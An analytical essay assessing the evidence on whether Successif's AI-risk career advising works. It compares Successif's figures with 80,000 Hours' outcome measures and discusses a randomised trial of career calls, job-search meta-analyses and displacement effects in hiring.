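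Successif is a better fit for an experienced security engineer who has chosen AI risk work and keeps getting interviews but no offers. It also suits someone who makes good plans but stops applying after the first few rejections. A person with two years' experience would probably do better with 80,000 Hours, Probably Good or a mentor.

All of these services are free, so people can combine them. An applicant could use the AI advisor to find openings, add a detailed profile to the headhunting database and work on applications with Successif. The main drawback is the time spent on forms and calls, which matters most to someone still working full-time.

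## What outcomes Successif reports and what they show

### Successif's own figures

Successif's July 2025 totals were more than 400 sessions with more than 200 people, or about two sessions per person. That average is uncertain because the totals are rounded. If the true totals were below 500 sessions and 300 people, the average would be between about 1.3 and 2.5.

An average of about two calls per person could come from very different programmes. If 200 people share 400 calls equally, each has two. If 150 of them have only one call, the other 50 average five, which is closer to the continuing relationship Successif promises. Successif says advisees usually have several calls. If so, most had at least two, and only a minority can have had many more.

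Successif also describes four advisees who received offers for a new kind of role. A school principal with project management experience got an offer to be a research manager at an AI governance think-tank. A consultant became a research manager at a technical AI risk organisation, and an engineer got an offer to work in communications at the same type of organisation. A digital designer became project director at an organisation working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

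These four cases show that people can move into the field from unlikely backgrounds. Successif chose them to make that point, and says other advisees moved to AI risk organisations without changing occupation. Its other three success stories are mainly about how to search for a job. They describe the advisee who spoke to about 100 people, the one who volunteered for four organisations and the one who set monthly targets for rejections. The volunteer gained a seat on an advisory board, which is rarely a paid job.

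The school principal is probably Moneer, the advisee who now works at Successif. In *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background*, he reports that his first offer came in June 2025, for a research manager job at an AI governance think-tank. He and the think-tank agreed that the job was a poor match because of his work-life balance, and a month later he joined Successif. An offer can therefore be a success for an advisee even if it doesn't fill a post. Moneer may also be the volunteer, since he helped several organisations with leadership and evaluation and joined the advisory board of one that works on AI safety. In that case, Successif's seven stories describe at most six people.

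It is also hard to say which service deserves the credit. During the same year, Moneer had a career coach from Consultants for Impact, took a BlueDot Impact course, went to two effective altruism conferences and helped run a round of High Impact Professionals' six-week programme. Each of these organisations could reasonably count him among its successes, so adding up the services' reported totals would count some people several times.

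In 2023 ClaireB told forum readers that Successif had interviewed 24 past advisees in depth and ran an anonymous survey twice a year. The accompanying post said Successif's methods for overcoming career obstacles had worked with "surprising efficacy". One reader asked for case studies or data on the programme's effects. Successif does not appear to have published the survey results, a placement rate or any session total later than July 2025.

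Successif's published numbers are not enough to calculate a placement rate. The four offers it reports among 200 people are only examples, and some of the 200 had probably just started, so the figures do not imply a rate of 2%. To calculate a proper rate, Successif would have to divide the number of people who took a job by the number who had had enough time to find one, say a year. It would also have to decide whether a fellowship or a three-month contract counts.

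Calculating a cost per placement requires the same missing count and the cost of the advising. If two years of advising had cost the $1,149,000 listed in Open Philanthropy's *Successif — Career Advising* (2024), each placement would have cost about $57,000 if there were 20 and about $11,500 if there were 100.

### What 80,000 Hours measures

80,000 Hours publishes more outcome data than Successif, but each of its measures is incomplete. People who had an advising call in 2024 rated its usefulness at 6.03 out of 7 on average. According to 80,000 Hours, the yearly average has stayed between 5.88 and 6.03 since 2020 while the number of calls has more than quadrupled, so growth does not seem to have made the calls worse. But people can find a call useful and still do nothing differently.

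A reader of Successif's 2023 post had seen this problem at workplaces that coached their managers. Managers would say that coaching had changed their whole approach, but it was always hard to tell whether they managed any better. The reader thought that what managers said and how well they managed were connected, but was not sure that one predicted the other.

80,000 Hours also says that 76% of the people it has advised changed their career plans to something higher impact, and that 95% would recommend the service to a friend. The 76% figure is more informative than a satisfaction score because it concerns decisions. But the advisees themselves judge whether the new plan is better, and they may abandon it after several rejections. 80,000 Hours does not state what share of advisees answered, and people who got little from a call may be less likely to reply. Changes of plan would be a poor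 measure for Successif, because its advisees have already decided to work on AI risk. It would learn more by tracking their interviews, offers and jobs.

80,000 Hours does count placements that it attributes to its job board, and it learned of about 181 new ones in its latest survey, of 91 employers. Its totals include fellowships, contract work, volunteer positions and scholarships as well as jobs. 80,000 Hours thinks the totals are too low because it hears about some placements late or never, and in 2025 it estimated that the true number could be up to three times as high. The 45 employers who gave usable answers said about 21% of their top candidates came through the board.

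Asking employers avoids hearing only from satisfied users. But the count includes anyone hired after finding the vacancy on the board, and a keen applicant might have seen the same advert on the employer's website a day later.

80,000 Hours comes closest to measuring a counterfactual effect, meaning the difference a service makes to what would have happened anyway, in its headhunting. Between 2023 and mid-2025 it ran 491 searches and knew of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference, or about one for every 20 searches. That is far fewer than the one in six searches in which it thinks its list included the person eventually hired. Some of the gap is probably people the employer would have found without help, though the two figures cover different periods and 80,000 Hours may not have heard about every placement.

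In the first half of 2025, 80,000 Hours counted 15 cases in which someone took a role that probably would not have been filled otherwise. In each case, the employer had not been considering the person, and the person had not applied by another route. This is good evidence that the employer would not have hired that person without the search, but weaker evidence that the role would have stayed empty, because the employer might have settled for someone else. 80,000 Hours still treats the value of its advising calls as something to investigate, and its 2026 advert for advisors lists designing analyses of whether advising works as one of the duties.

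### Would advisees have found jobs anyway?

Successif's advisees cared enough about AI risk to apply, and Successif scores their applications before admitting them, so many might do well without help. Suppose that 30% of 200 advisees would have found AI risk work within a year on their own, and that advising raises this to 36%. Successif could then truthfully report 72 placements, but advising would have caused only 12 of them.

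Selection can also make a service look worse than it is. People may be more likely to ask for help after dozens of rejections, so a low placement rate among them would not prove that the advice was useless.

A randomised trial deals with selection by assigning help at random. Animal Advocacy Careers, a career service for people who want to help animals, ran one on its one-to-one calls and reported the results in 2021. It invited 68 of its 134 applicants, chosen at random, to a call of about an hour, similar in style to those of 80,000 Hours, and 62 took part. The rest received an apology by email. Six months after applying, both groups answered questions about their attitudes, career plans, recent actions and expected impact.

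The share of people who reported a new role that they thought would help them do more for animals was about 10 percentage points higher in the invited group than in the control group. The difference was similar for the share who had discussed their career plans in depth with several people. The invited group also expected to have slightly more impact, but the two groups' attitudes hardly differed, and the difference in career plans was not statistically significant. Animal Advocacy Careers called the results tentative evidence of a positive effect.

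The trial's main weakness is that more people in the control group than in the invited group failed to complete the second survey, which could make the calls look effective when they aren't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group has 60 people and 15 in each find a new role, so the calls have no effect. Everyone in the invited group replies, which gives a success rate of 25%. In the control group, 20 people don't reply, including 9 who found roles and have lost interest in the service that turned them down. The survey then shows 6 successes among 40 people, or 15%, and the calls seem to have helped one person in ten.

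The trial was also small. If 20% of the control group and 30% of the invited group had found new roles, the margin of error on that ten-point difference would have been about 15 points either way, even if everyone had replied. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reanalysed the data with other methods and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant.

Animal Advocacy Careers also looked up participants' jobs on LinkedIn 7.5 to 13 months after they applied, which avoids the problem of missing replies. It found the results promising but warned that the ratings were subjective and that many people would not yet have had time to carry out their plans. One commenter thought that tracking many participants this way could give very meaningful estimates, and suggested that the raters not know which group each person was in.

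The trial tested a single conversation about career direction, so it is better evidence about 80,000 Hours' calls than about months of application reviews and mock interviews. Evidence on job-search support is stronger but comes from other labour markets. *Effectiveness of job search interventions* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2014) combined results from 47 programmes tested in experiments or in quasi-experiments, which compare groups without fully random assignment. Participants' odds of finding a job were 2.67 times those of the control groups.

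Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so an odds ratio of 2.67 does not mean that participants were 2.67 times as likely to find work. If 30% of a control group found jobs, their odds would be 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 2.67 gives odds of about 1.14, meaning that about 53% of participants would find jobs. If only 5% of the control group found jobs, the same ratio would mean that about 12% of participants did. Even an increase from 5% to 12% would be large for a free service.

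The analysis gives some support to Successif's mix of practical help and encouragement. Liu and colleagues found that programmes worked only when they both developed skills and strengthened motivation. Programmes did better if they taught people to search for jobs and present themselves well, built their confidence, set goals or arranged social support. Successif offers something of each kind, including mock interviews and a chat group.

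But the programmes helped middle-aged job-seekers less than younger or older ones, and Successif's advisees are mostly in mid-career. Getting one of a few hundred posts in a specialised field is also harder than finding any job. Many advisees already have work, so without an offer they would often stay in their current jobs. The average effect of the 47 programmes is therefore a reason to expect some benefit from Successif, but a poor guide to how much.

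Newer research does not fill the gap. *Do Online Career Counseling Interventions Work?* (2026) combines 14 studies with 1,721 participants. Online counseling is closer to Successif's remote advice, but the paper examines psychological outcomes. Greater confidence may help someone get a job, but it doesn't show that they got one.

Successif would struggle to run a convincing trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% at the usual significance level, it would need roughly 290 people in each group, far more in total than it had advised by July 2025. Because it already scores applicants, it could more easily follow up those who fell just short of admission and compare them with those who just got in, since the two groups should be similar. If it still admits most applicants, though, there will be few rejected people to compare.

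### Who would have had the job instead?

Even if Successif's support gets an advisee a job, the field may gain less than the advisee does. When several good applicants compete for one post, hiring the advisee means rejecting someone else, which economists call displacement. Unless the post would otherwise have stayed empty, the field gains only the difference between the advisee's work in that post and the work of the person who would have been hired instead.

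Ordinary trials can miss displacement, which can even make them exaggerate the benefit of coaching. For example, 200 people might compete for 60 jobs, with 100 of the people receiving coaching. Without coaching, 30 people in each group would find work. If coaching helps ten people get jobs that would otherwise have gone to the uncoached group, 40 coached people and 20 uncoached people find work. A trial would show a gap of 20 percentage points, although the total number of people in work had not changed.

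Crépon and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, tested whether helping some job-seekers in France made it harder for others to find work. They varied the share of young, educated job-seekers who received placement help across local labour markets. They then compared people who got no help in areas where many of their rivals did with people in areas where nobody did. Part of the participants' gain came at the expense of those who received no help, particularly where the job market was weak. AI risk work has few posts and many applicants for most of them, so displacement could be at least as serious there.

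Animal Advocacy Careers (2022) tried to allow for such problems with a unit it calls an "Importance- and Counterfactuals-Adjusted Placement". One unit is roughly the value of making a top candidate appear out of nowhere and take an average job at an effective animal charity. By late 2022 it credited its online course with five units, based partly on interviews with people who had taken the course and then found such jobs. It later reported a much larger unadjusted total of 105 roles filled in five years across all its programmes. The adjustment relies on people's guesses about what they would have done otherwise, but even a rough guess gives donors a better idea of what they are paying for than a count of jobs does.

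Successif's best reply to the displacement argument is that experienced people are scarce in some roles. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* concludes that the field probably needs more leaders because senior talent is scarce, though it warns that many of the available sources are outdated or unreliable. For these senior roles, the next-best candidate may be much weaker, or the employer may leave the post open for months.

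How scarce good candidates are depends on the job. An employer with 130 applicants for a chief of staff post probably has a good second choice, but one filling a senior operations job in San Francisco may not, because so few of Successif's strongest advisees would move for such a job. An advisee willing to relocate could make a real difference there.

The number of posts is not completely fixed either. A capable head of operations can help an organisation hire more researchers, and some experienced people raise money and start projects that employ others. If they succeed, they may create openings for the junior applicants now competing for too few jobs, although new projects may compete with existing ones for grants.
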